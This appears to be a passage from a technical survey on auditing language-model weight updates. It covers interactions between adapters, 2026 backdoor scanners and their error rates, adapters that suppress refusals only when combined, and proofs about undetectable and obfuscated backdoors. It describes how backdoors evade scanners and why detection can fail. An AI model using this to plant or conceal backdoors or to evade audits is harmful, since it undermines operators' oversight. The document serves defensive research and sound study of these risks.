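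More direct evidence comes from Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, who measured two-way interactions in language models. A language model computes a raw score for every possible next word and converts these scores into probabilities. For each pair of updates, they predicted the merged model's raw scores by adding those of the two single-update models and subtracting those of the base model, which amounts to setting I₁₂ to zero for every word. They then measured how far the actual probabilities were from the predicted ones, as a percentage of how far the merged model had moved from the base model. With rank-16 adapters of equal norm for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the results on coding prompts were:

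| Pair of updates | Departure from additivity |
|---|---|
| Code and a random direction | 0.4% |
| Code and mathematics | 2.5% |
| Code and safety | 8.5% |
| Code and code, from separate training runs | 9.3% |

The last figure is hard to compare with the others, because two updates for the same task push the model twice as far in a similar direction. The other figures suggest that a random update is a poor substitute for a real second update. An auditor who tested an adapter together with random noise would find almost no interaction.

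The angle between two updates isn't a reliable guide to whether they interact either. The two updates in the product example are exactly perpendicular, yet their entire joint effect is an interaction. Updates for different tasks may therefore interfere even though Ilharco and colleagues found that they are usually close to perpendicular. Zhu and colleagues tried to predict interactions from summaries of the weights and of the training data, but failed on held-out pairs. They did better with a coarse prediction based on the type of task. Before training adapters for summarisation and translation, they predicted which pairs would interact more, and all eight comparisons matched the prediction.

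How far a pair of updates departs from additivity depends as much on the choice of prompts as on the choice of updates. The safety and translation pair departed by 3.8% on mathematics prompts and by 38.7% on summarisation prompts. Prompt format also matters. On one set of coding prompts, the departure was 6.9 percentage points larger for the code and safety pair than for the code and mathematics pair. This gap fell to 0.3 points when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the instruction template used to train the adapters, and rose to 12.5 points with a chat template not used in their training.

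The interaction may have persisted despite the collapse to 0.3 points, which a companion study cited by Zhu and colleagues attributes to a larger denominator. Two other phrasings in the training format made the separate effects of the updates 11 to 35 times larger, so the same interaction looked small by comparison. An auditor should therefore record the absolute size of an interaction as well as the ratio. Tests of working code were too noisy to distinguish no difference between the pairs from a moderate one.

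There is less evidence on larger sets of updates. Kim and Wang trained a second network to correct the weights of merged image models. Averaged over all sets of two to eight updates, merged models kept 82.0% of their single-task accuracy without correction. Training the second network on single updates alone left this at 82.0%. Including pairs in the training raised it to 90.4%, including triples raised it to 94.4%, and including all larger sets raised it to at most 95.9%. Non-malicious updates to image models therefore seem to interact mostly in pairs and triples.

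None of these measurements provides a value for η, because they are averages over ordinary prompts and honest updates, while η has to hold for every combination that a tampering source might supply. A source trying to create a strong six-way interaction need not supply updates that behave like typical honest ones. The averages are still useful for estimating what a test of pairs would normally show, and so for identifying unusual results.

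### Safety and conjunctive capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) proves a theorem about AI agents and software tools that closely resembles the problem with updates. Spera describes a system by its capabilities and a list of rules, each of which grants a further capability to anyone who has certain others. A set of capabilities is safe if no chain of rules leads from it to a forbidden capability. The theorem is that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one.

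The proof needs three capabilities and one rule. Suppose one agent can read a confidential database and another can send messages to outsiders. The rule is that these two capabilities together allow a third, leaking the data, which is forbidden. If the score is 1 when a leak is possible and 0 otherwise, it is 0 with neither agent, 0 with either agent alone and 1 with both, so the interaction term is 1. Separate checks miss the leak because the rule has more than one prerequisite. If every rule had just one, any capability the pair could gain would be available to one of the agents alone, and separate checks would be enough.

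Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is old. Security researchers have studied for decades how people combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. To show that such rules are common, Spera examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI agents used several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step with joint prerequisites. That figure describes tool use, so it can't be applied to weight updates.

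The conclusion carries over to weight updates, since the completing update described earlier shows that a harmless update can produce harm when combined with another. But the theorem doesn't involve hiding. An auditor who inspects the first agent sees exactly what it can do and can use the list of rules to work out which additional capability would make it dangerous. Neural networks have no such list, so an auditor of updates can't do the same calculation.

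Capabilities in Spera's model also never disappear, so every subset of a safe set is safe. But weight updates can cancel each other. An update that makes a model produce insults may be harmless when combined with another that suppresses them, but harmful alone. Testing the full set therefore doesn't show that the remaining updates are safe after an operator removes one.

### Which properties survive combination

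Vanagas and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion for models that withhold some abilities from some users. They rewrote 84 weight matrices of a language model so that an operator can lower the rank of each one separately. They wanted to suppress knowledge about hazardous subjects without damaging the rest. A profile sets a rank for each matrix, and someone subject to two profiles gets the lower of the two ranks at every matrix.

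They prove that suppression survives further restrictions if lowering a rank never improves the model's accuracy on the hazardous subject. A combined profile is at least as restrictive as each of its parts, so under this assumption its accuracy is no higher. The assumption is not strictly true, since accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements of a single restriction, by up to 4.3 percentage points. It held better for combined profiles, the case the proof relies on. On questions kept back for the final test, combining profiles restored at most 2.4 points of accuracy, and no increase was statistically significant. The guarantee doesn't extend to users who share their answers, since they can send each question to whoever has the least restricted version for that subject.

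No comparable guarantee exists for the abilities that the model should keep. Suppose the model answers a question correctly as long as its margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one, is positive. Two restrictions each reduce this margin by 0.6 on every question:

| Configuration | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.0 | 100% |
| First restriction | 0.4 | 100% |
| Second restriction | 0.4 | 100% |
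| Both restrictions | −0.2 | 0% |

The margins are exactly additive, but accuracy has an interaction term of −1. Vanagas and colleagues conclude that no formula can bound the combined loss of accuracy from the separate losses alone, because both can be zero when the combined loss is total. They observed milder cases in practice. In one experiment, the model answered 92 questions correctly under either of two profiles, but got 3 of them wrong under both together. In another model, no single profile changed accuracy on a group of unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points.

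This negative result applies to weight updates because lowering the rank of a matrix means subtracting part of it, which is an update, and restrictions on different matrices combine by addition. The guarantee about suppression doesn't extend to arbitrary updates, because it relies on restrictions that only remove something. An arbitrary update can add abilities as easily as remove them, so a later update could restore what an earlier one suppressed.

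In this division, refusing harmful requests is one of the abilities to be kept, for which no guarantee exists. Two updates might each leave every refusal in place but together remove them all. Single-update tests can do better by measuring the margin. If a fall of 1 in the margin is enough to change the answer, the threshold for each of two updates is 0.5. When each update lowers the margin by 0.6, an auditor who measures the margin would reject both, while one who records only whether the model refused would see no change from either.

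## How well do existing checks of single updates work?

In 2026, researchers published several scanners for single updates. Most caught nearly all the backdoors in their own main tests, and some raised no false alarms. But in each study, the researchers put a complete backdoor into one update, and that backdoor was usually similar to those they had used to design the scanner.

### Statistics of the weights

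Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers, most of which come from singular values. Any matrix of rank r is a sum of r mutually perpendicular matrices of rank 1, and the singular values are the sizes of these pieces. A backdoor often links one trigger to one response, so they expected a single piece to dominate a backdoored update. For each matrix they compute:

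- the largest singular value
- the norm, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values
- the concentration, which is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values as shares of their sum, which is low if a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high if a few entries are far larger than the rest.

Two invented rank-4 updates show how the statistics respond:

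| Singular values | Norm | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The scanner computes these five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in layer 21 and combines them into a score by logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a coefficient learned from labelled examples. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate scanner for each of three models with two to three billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to fit each scanner, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. The scanners classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

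With only 50 clean test adapters per model, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence). The test was also fairly easy, because the backdoored test adapters had the same two types of trigger as the ones used for fitting, and the clean test adapters came from four of the eight data sets used for fitting. No single statistic was enough. The most informative one was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, so an operator would need a new labelled collection of adapters for every model family.

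In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) used a simpler statistic to separate backdoored adapters from clean ones. Lelle trained adapters that make Qwen2.5-1.5B classify prompts as attacks or harmless. The backdoored ones called an attack harmless if it came with a reference to a certain internet standard. The standard deviation of the update's norm across 196 matrices, adjusted for matrix size, was higher for all 30 backdoored adapters than for any of the 4 clean ones. Measures of how far one singular value dominates, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found informative, did little better than chance. Both results may be right, since the two studies used different tasks and matrices, but if they are, backdoors have no common signature in the weights.

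The highest clean value and the lowest backdoored value were also only about 1% apart. Lelle set the threshold at the highest of the four clean values. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a 1/5 chance of exceeding it, because each of the five is equally likely to have the largest value.

The method failed on Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same family. A random backdoored adapter had a higher value than a random clean one only 64.5% of the time, where chance would be 50%. None of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried reached 70%. The backdoor shifted the main statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters in the small model, but by only a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one. In the larger model, the random seed used in training also had more effect than the backdoor.

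Thresholds didn't carry over between ranks either. The rank 16 threshold flagged all three clean adapters of rank 32 and missed all three backdoored adapters of rank 8. On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic no longer worked, but four others separated three backdoored adapters from three clean ones. This is weak evidence, because a statistic unrelated to backdoors has a one in ten chance of completely separating two groups of three, in either direction.

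### Reading words out of the weights

Other scanners try to identify the words an update reacts to or favours. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every word-piece in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight change in the early layers acts on it. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model give similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how far each word-piece's score exceeds its average across a few clean fine-tunes. With the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top word-piece out of 49,152 was "ledger".

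In Khilar's tests on two small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the test triggers, so this is better evidence than a statistic chosen after seeing the results. However, the updates were full fine-tunes, and the models had well under a billion weights. Khilar quotes TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, as concluding that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

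The clean fine-tunes are a small sample from the reference distribution, so their training matters. A version of Khilar's method wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models that came from a different training recipe. With all updates rescaled to a common size, it flagged none of the 6 and still detected every backdoor. Detecting a backdoor doesn't show how to remove it. After Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

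In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) looks for the words that an update makes a model write. A script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and produces a one-page list of the words most affected. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then reads the list and a brief describing what the update is supposed to change. The brief is useful because a change that one customer ordered may be an attack on another, and no statistic of the weights can distinguish the two cases.

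Bulut tested this on Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, writing code for web requests. With the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the code contact an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". On a typical page, the revealing row showed that the update favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full updates and described the change correctly in all 40. The reviewer flagged none after Bulut deleted the revealing rows, and one when the brief allowed the redirect.

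The reviewer flagged none of the 80 clean updates that Bulut had trained as counterparts to the backdoored ones, but in a larger test it flagged 7 of 320 clean updates, or 2.2%. In a collection of 100,000 updates of which 100 are backdoored, a reviewer with these error rates would flag about 85 backdoored updates and about 2,200 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged updates would be backdoored. An operator who combines six clean updates would see at least one false alarm about 12% of the time.

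A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Across all the conditions Bulut compared, the difference in accuracy between the script and the language model was not statistically significant.

Detection depended heavily on the type of backdoor:

| Hidden change | Updates flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" (used to design the page) | 40 of 47 |
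| Redirect to a new destination | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| An additional web request | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

### Running the model with one update

The reviewer found none of 48 backdoored adapters from their weights. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, but one of the page's two tables covers another part of the last layer, so that table was empty. The backdoors were still detectable. Bulut gave the base model and the updated model six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and listed the words that the update made at least twice as likely. This took only twelve runs and no knowledge of the trigger. The same reviewer did better with this list:

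| | From the weights | From the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full updates flagged | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean counterparts flagged | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Backdoored adapters flagged | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters flagged | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The comparison works because these backdoors also affect the model when their triggers are absent. On ordinary tasks, the update made "invalid" more likely where "test" was correct, though rarely likely enough for the model to write it. The comparison would miss a backdoor without such side effects.

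Lelle searched for triggers by putting 21 phrases in front of prompts that a sound classifier should recognise as attacks. An adapter is suspicious if one phrase makes it call far more of these prompts harmless than the average phrase does. The check caught all 30 backdoored adapters and flagged none of the 4 clean ones, even though the exact trigger was not among the phrases. Some phrases did refer to other standards in the trigger's series (RFCs), and without them the check missed 5 of the 30. The weight statistic caught those five, so the two checks complemented each other on this model.

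The thresholds for this check carried over to other models better than the weight thresholds did. Without adjustment, the check correctly classified eleven adapters for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 1B, although only two of them were clean. Choosing the phrases is harder. From the same training examples, the small Qwen model learned to react to "RFC", while the Llama model learned to react to "per", the first word of the trigger. When Lelle used an unrelated trigger, none of the phrases resembled it, and the comparison with the average phrase failed entirely.

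More elaborate searches also have mixed results. According to Khilar, the best published scanner of this kind found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Bulut describes a study that let GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 read each model's weights and run it. They flagged 73% and 56% of 114 tampered models, respectively. GPT-6 Astra flagged one of 103 untampered public models and gave no verdict on the other 102.

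### Tampering designed around the test

All these figures compare honest updates with one kind of tampered update, so they show that P is far from that particular Q. A test's detection rate minus its false alarm rate can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between P and Q, so Bulut's main result implies that the TV between clean and backdoored full updates is at least roughly 0.83. An attacker who has read the paper can choose a different Q, for which the experiment gives no lower bound on the TV.

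If a scanner uses only a few statistics, an attacker can vary an update in many ways without changing them. A rank-16 adapter for four matrices with 4,096 rows and columns stores about 524,000 numbers, so a vast number of different updates can have the same values for 20 statistics. That alone doesn't show that any of these updates is harmful. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade their scanner. They expect evasion to make the backdoor less effective, but didn't test this.

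Khilar did test evasion on the trigger-reading scanner, which did not identify the trigger in any of the eight models trained to evade it. The backdoors in these models still worked every time, so evasion did not make them less effective. The trigger was still the top candidate in at least one place in each network, but the scanner missed it because it reports only the highest score across all places, so a different test might have found it.

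### A theorem about unknown backdoors

Pichler and colleagues prove a limit on developers' ability to build a scanner that works against every attacker. In their setting, an attacker replaces some of a model's clean training examples, which come from a distribution P₀, with examples from a distribution P_b. The detector receives all N training examples and knows P₀ exactly, but doesn't know P_b. This is more information than an auditor of weights would have, because the weights contain no information about the training data that isn't in the data themselves.

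The detector's error rate must be at most α for every pair of distributions with a TV of at least 1 − β. This condition favours the detector by excluding subtle backdoors. If β is 0.001, someone who knew both distributions could tell a single replacement from a clean example with an error of at most 0.05%. Let |X| be the number of values that a training example can take. Such a detector can exist only if

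N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼(ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α))).

If β is positive and α is below ½, the right-hand side grows with the square root of |X|. If there are infinitely many possible values, no finite training set is large enough, so the detector can only guess.

To prove this, Pichler and colleagues consider clean examples drawn uniformly from all |X| values. The attacker secretly picks a random list of about β|X| values and draws the replacements from it. A detector that doesn't know the list can't tell whether a given value is on it, since every value is equally common in clean data. Only repeated values could reveal the list and, as with shared birthdays, these become likely only once the number of draws approaches the square root of the list's length.

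For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound is about 60 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. For MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, it is about 10⁹⁴². If each training example is a text of 20 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is about 4 × 10⁴⁵.

The theorem shows that for every detector, there is some clean distribution and some backdoor that defeat it. Perfect hiding would require one backdoor that defeats every detector, which the theorem doesn't establish. In the proof, anyone who knew the attacker's list could easily find the replacements. The proof also uses a clean distribution that is uniform over all possible values, and real images and texts are nowhere near uniform.

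Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when examples can take few enough values. If the attacker replaces a fraction γ of the examples, a detector with error α exists whenever

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/|X|²).

This detector compares how often each value occurs with how often it should occur. About 26,500 examples are enough when there are ten possible values, a tenth of the examples are replaced, and α and β are the same as before.

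Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific settings, as published successes show. They rule out only a universal detector that assumes nothing about the attacker or the data. The 2026 scanners' successes are compatible with the theorem because each scanner relies on an assumption about the backdoor, such as that one piece of the update dominates or that the backdoor slightly changes the answers to ordinary prompts. Pichler and colleagues also recommend that evaluations let the attacker adapt to the detector, but not the reverse.

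### Adapters that pass alone and misbehave together

Experiments confirm that tests of single updates can miss interactions between updates. In *LoRango*, a September 2026 study of image generators, the unwanted behaviour appeared in 2.8–4.6% of outputs with either adapter alone and in about 98% with both. The study cites a similar result for language models, in which adapters that seemed harmless individually suppressed refusals when combined.

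Such results show that the tests used on the single adapters failed, but they don't prove that the adapters were hidden in the information-theoretic sense. An auditor who knew which behaviour to look for could have detected the tampered image adapters. Ordinary adapters never produced the behaviour in 3,000 images, while a tampered adapter that produced it at a rate of 2.8% would have more than a 99% chance of showing it at least once in 200 images. An auditor who didn't know the behaviour might still find a difference in the weights. Proving statistical hiding would require a bound on the total variation distance between tampered and honest adapters.

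## Does inspecting the complete composed model solve the problem?

An operator who has all the updates can add them to the base model and inspect the result. If honest models lack a behaviour, no choice of updates can hide it from an inspector with unlimited computing time. An inspector with realistic computing time may still miss it, because there are far too many possible triggers to try. Inspecting the weights directly might be quicker, unless someone has arranged them so that nobody can work out what they do.

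### Obfuscation

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that its code is very hard to understand, but it still gives the same outputs and runs at a comparable speed (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*).

The most ambitious way to make the third requirement precise is to treat the program as a black box, so that someone can feasibly learn from the rewritten code only what they could also learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. If weights could be obfuscated this well, reading them would give an inspector no advantage over running the model.

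Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve black-box obfuscation for every program. A simplified version of their argument uses two programs. The first outputs a secret password on one secret input and 0 on all others. The second takes the code of any program, runs it on that secret input, and outputs 1 if the result is the password and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only query the two programs will almost certainly see only zeros. Someone who has the first program's code, however scrambled, can give it to the second and get a 1. The code therefore always reveals something that queries don't. Black-box obfuscation may still be possible for many particular programs.

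Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal. It requires that when two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no feasible test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. This doesn't guarantee that any particular fact about a program stays hidden, but it is enough for many cryptographic purposes. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to achieve it under well-studied assumptions. The known methods are still far too slow for practical use.

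### Models that only look honest

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the danger of backdoors with a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside company. The company might keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a slight change, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount.

Their first theorem is that any model has a backdoored version for which a feasible inspector, limited to querying the original and the backdoored model, can't find even one input on which the two differ. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist. This is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography, since it requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even an inspector who has seen some backdoored inputs can't use them to make new ones without the key.

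The theorem doesn't cover an inspector who can read the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that the added logic is explicit in the weights and easy to find there. The theorem therefore limits someone auditing an online service more than an operator who has the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability against inspectors who have all the weights for two narrow classes of models. The first is models built on random Fourier features, which pass the data through a fixed layer of random cosine functions and train only a simple classifier on the results. The second is ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The inspector may also have the training data and the random numbers the trainer claims to have used.

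In both classes, the honest algorithm draws the hidden weights from a known bell curve, so the proofs have an exact reference distribution. Nobody has one for ordinary trained weights. Each proof also needs a problem that no feasible algorithm can solve:

- For random Fourier features, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A typical lattice problem is to find the shortest step from one grid point to another.
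- For ReLU networks, the problem is to detect a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points that someone has added to a random network.

An undetectable backdoor may not be useful. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, anyone can efficiently find input changes for the Fourier models that work better than those the secret key provides, so the key gives its owner no advantage over anyone else.

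The theorems also limit what inspection can certify. Suppose a training method guaranteed that small changes to an input never alter the answer. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in its models, an inspector using a feasible amount of computation couldn't distinguish a robust model from one in which a small change to any input could alter the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this limit applies to future training methods as well as existing ones.

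In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored models in a series of statistical tests. But a few tests failing to find a difference is weak evidence that every feasible test must fail, and the researchers didn't attempt to reproduce the part of the proof that links detection to lattice problems.

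### When honest developers obfuscate too

Kalavasis and colleagues extend undetectability to neural networks in general, but they redefine an honest model as a network that is trained by any method and then obfuscated before release. They prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a dishonest developer can release a backdoored network that no feasible inspector can tell from an honest one, even with all the weights. They extend the approach to language models under a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

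An obfuscated network is a neural version of a rewritten logic circuit, so it would stand out among ordinary fine-tuned models even if nobody could tell what it did. An operator can refuse it for that reason alone. Developers don't currently obfuscate the adapters they publish, but Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest developers have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. If honest developers started doing so, refusing obfuscated models would become harder because the operator would have to refuse theirs too.

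### Backdoors hidden from unlimited inspectors

The theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues on statistically undetectable backdoors also applies to inspectors with unlimited computing time. It covers networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that training never changes. This turns n input numbers into a smaller number m, and the matrix entries come independently from a bell curve.
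- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither magnify nor shrink the difference between two inputs too much. The ratio of their largest to their smallest magnification is the distortion, ρ.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Trained language models don't normally have a frozen random first layer that compresses the input, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that the constraints are reasonable in some settings. For example, random compression is a standard way to shorten data while roughly preserving distances.

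The backdoor produces collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with almost the same output. Someone could use them to make a security system overlook a dangerous input or raise a false alarm. The trainer can use a secret to turn any input into one half of such a pair.

The first part of the theorem says that the total variation distance (TV) between honest and backdoored models is at most of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. The second part concerns the strength of the backdoor. Strength compares the closest collision that anyone can feasibly find without the secret with the worst collision that the secret provides. If the first pair's outputs are a thousand times further apart, the strength is 1,000. Up to smaller factors, the strength is at least of order

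2^(n/m) / (ρ√(nm)).

Take n = 10,000 and m = 100, and ignore constants and logarithms. The total variation distance (TV) is then about 0.1, so the best test is right about 55% of the time. The strength is about 10²⁷ divided by the distortion. Leaky ReLU, a common activation function, divides negative inputs by 100 and so can multiply the distortion by 100 in each layer. Ten such layers would reduce the strength to about 10⁷, which is still very large.

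The theorem guarantees much less for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues built a demonstration with n = 784 and m = 256, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is about 8, far less than √(nm), which is 448. Ignoring constants again, the theorem guarantees neither good hiding nor a useful backdoor at this size.

The limit on TV is also nearly tight, and a simple test that adds up the squares of all entries in the first layer comes close to it. In the example with n = 10,000 and m = 100, this sum averages 1,000,000 for honest models and about 100 less for backdoored ones. The sum typically varies by about 1,400, so the test is right only about 51% of the time on one model. But if a trainer supplied 1,000 independent models and had tampered with either all or none of them, adding up their sums would give the right answer about 87% of the time.

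How well the backdoor is hidden depends on whether the arithmetic wraps around, as it does for secret sharing. Bogdanov and colleagues compare their matrices with older cryptographic functions that have the same kind of backdoor. In some functions that use wrap-around arithmetic, every instance has exactly the same number of collisions, and the backdoor is perfectly hidden. With ordinary numbers, the number of collisions varies between matrices, which causes the small leak.

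### Why this doesn't contradict the earlier bound

The limit on hiding a complete set of updates applies only to behaviours that honest models lack, and honest networks of this class already contain collisions. A counting argument shows why. Consider changing every input number by either +1 or −1, which can be done in 2ⁿ ways. For a randomly chosen pattern of changes, the probability that a given first-layer output moves by less than κ√n is roughly κ, if κ is small. The probability that all m outputs move so little is therefore roughly κᵐ. The expected number of patterns with this property is then about

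2ⁿ × κᵐ,

which exceeds 1 once κ is larger than 2^(−n/m). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, an honest first layer should therefore have patterns that move every output by less than about 10⁻²⁸. An expected number above 1 doesn't by itself show that most matrices have such a pattern. Bogdanov and colleagues close this gap by proving that the number of patterns rarely strays far from its average.

An inspector with unlimited computing power could find these patterns by trying all 2ⁿ possibilities, but would find them in both honest and backdoored networks. The trainer has an advantage because they already know one, and finding one is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard. In experiments with n = 100 and m = 10, the best of three search methods found a pattern that changed the outputs by 0.03, while the planted pattern changed them by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. However, the statistical guarantee does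 not cover a planted pattern that strong, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a feasible test could detect backdoors of this strength.

An auditor who considers such collisions unacceptable should therefore reject this type of network, regardless of who trained it. Bogdanov and colleagues propose that the trainer could also use their knowledge legitimately, to prove ownership of the model, because the ability to produce an extremely close collision is good evidence of having trained it.

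### Trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 try to extend undetectability to image classifiers used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that backdoors in already trained networks are undetectable, assuming that no feasible algorithm solves sparse PCA detection. The problem is to decide whether a set of random vectors varies slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. In their experiments, the detection rates of three published detectors exceeded the false alarm rates by only 0.12 on average.

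The proof by Choudhary and colleagues depends on comparing backdoored models with clean models that have random noise added to their weights, not with clean models as developers release them. Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy models don't occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept any model that behaves like a clean one, and they prove that, under certain conditions, the noise doesn't change the model's answers.

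This argument applies to a detector that must never reject a harmless model. An operator who combines updates can be stricter. The base weights are public, so subtracting them would expose the noise, and the operator could refuse any update that contains unexplained noise. The proof shows only that nobody can feasibly tell noise with a backdoor from noise without one.

The guarantee also describes behaviour as the layers become very wide, so it may have little bearing on the networks in the experiments. In ResNet-18, one of the three architectures, the backdoor lowered average accuracy on a standard set of photographs from 86.8% to 78.3%, while noise alone left it at 86.8%. An auditor who knew the original accuracy could use this drop as a test. The test would be much less useful for the vision transformer, whose accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on any of the three data sets.

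Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can detect their backdoors, but they don't have a full proof. They say a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which doesn't exist yet. None of the defences they tested removed the backdoor without making the model unusable.

They also assume that the inspector can't train clean models for comparison. That assumption fits a customer who has outsourced all training, but an auditor of adapters can usually fine-tune the public base model. Depending on the image classes, the triggers also fooled clean models between 0% and 96% of the time, compared with 85% to 100% for backdoored ones. Where the clean rate is high, an inspector has little to detect.

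None of these theorems covers the case where several sources each supply an ordinary low-rank adapter for a trained language model. They show that for some kinds of model, having all the weights doesn't guarantee detection, but they leave open whether detection is feasible in this case.

### When defence is possible

An operator can also ask whether a particular input activates a backdoor, instead of whether the model contains one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this question as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

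1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a known class.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but disagree with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to say which.

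The defender sees the complete description of the function and can draw more inputs. A class of functions is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins almost every time, whatever the attacker does.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose the class consists of functions that return yes on exactly one input. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the original function, the original could return yes on the trigger and the second function could return yes on an unrelated random input. Whichever function the defender received, the input that came with it would be unrelated to the one on which the function returns yes, so no strategy could do better than guessing.

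For a defender with unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. For example, functions that return yes for all numbers above some threshold and no for the rest have a VC dimension of 1, because they can return either answer for a single number but can't return yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is the larger of ½ and 1 minus an amount proportional to the VC dimension times ε.

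The defender learns a new function from a modest sample of the suspect function's answers and uses it to predict the answer on the given input. The sample is unlikely to contain an input on which the backdoored function differs from the original, so the prediction tends to match the original. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. The proof shows that the probability of error is less than about 15 times the VC dimension times ε. If the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender wins more than 99.9% of the time.

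Large neural networks have a very high VC dimension, but a backdoor can be rare enough for this bound to be useful. With a VC dimension of 10 billion, ε must be well below one in 150 billion. If all sequences are equally likely, a trigger of 20 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 is far rarer than that. The difficulty is again computing time, because the general strategy takes exponentially long.

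Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists too. Defence can be much faster than learning. Their example is decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input before giving an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how many questions the tree asks.

Suppose the backdoor may affect at most one input in 2⁶⁰. If the original tree applies *a* tests to the trigger and the backdoored tree applies *b*, every input with the same results on these *a* + *b* tests reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, so the trees disagree on it. Such inputs make up at least one in 2^(*a*+*b*) of all inputs. So *a* + *b* must be at least 60, and at least one of the trees must apply 30 or more tests. If the original tree has 1,000 leaves, the probability that a random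 input reaches a leaf that deep in it is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. A long series of tests is therefore a strong sign of a backdoor.

Obfuscation limits these positive results. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for general logic circuits of realistic size. They don't know whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with very few layers.

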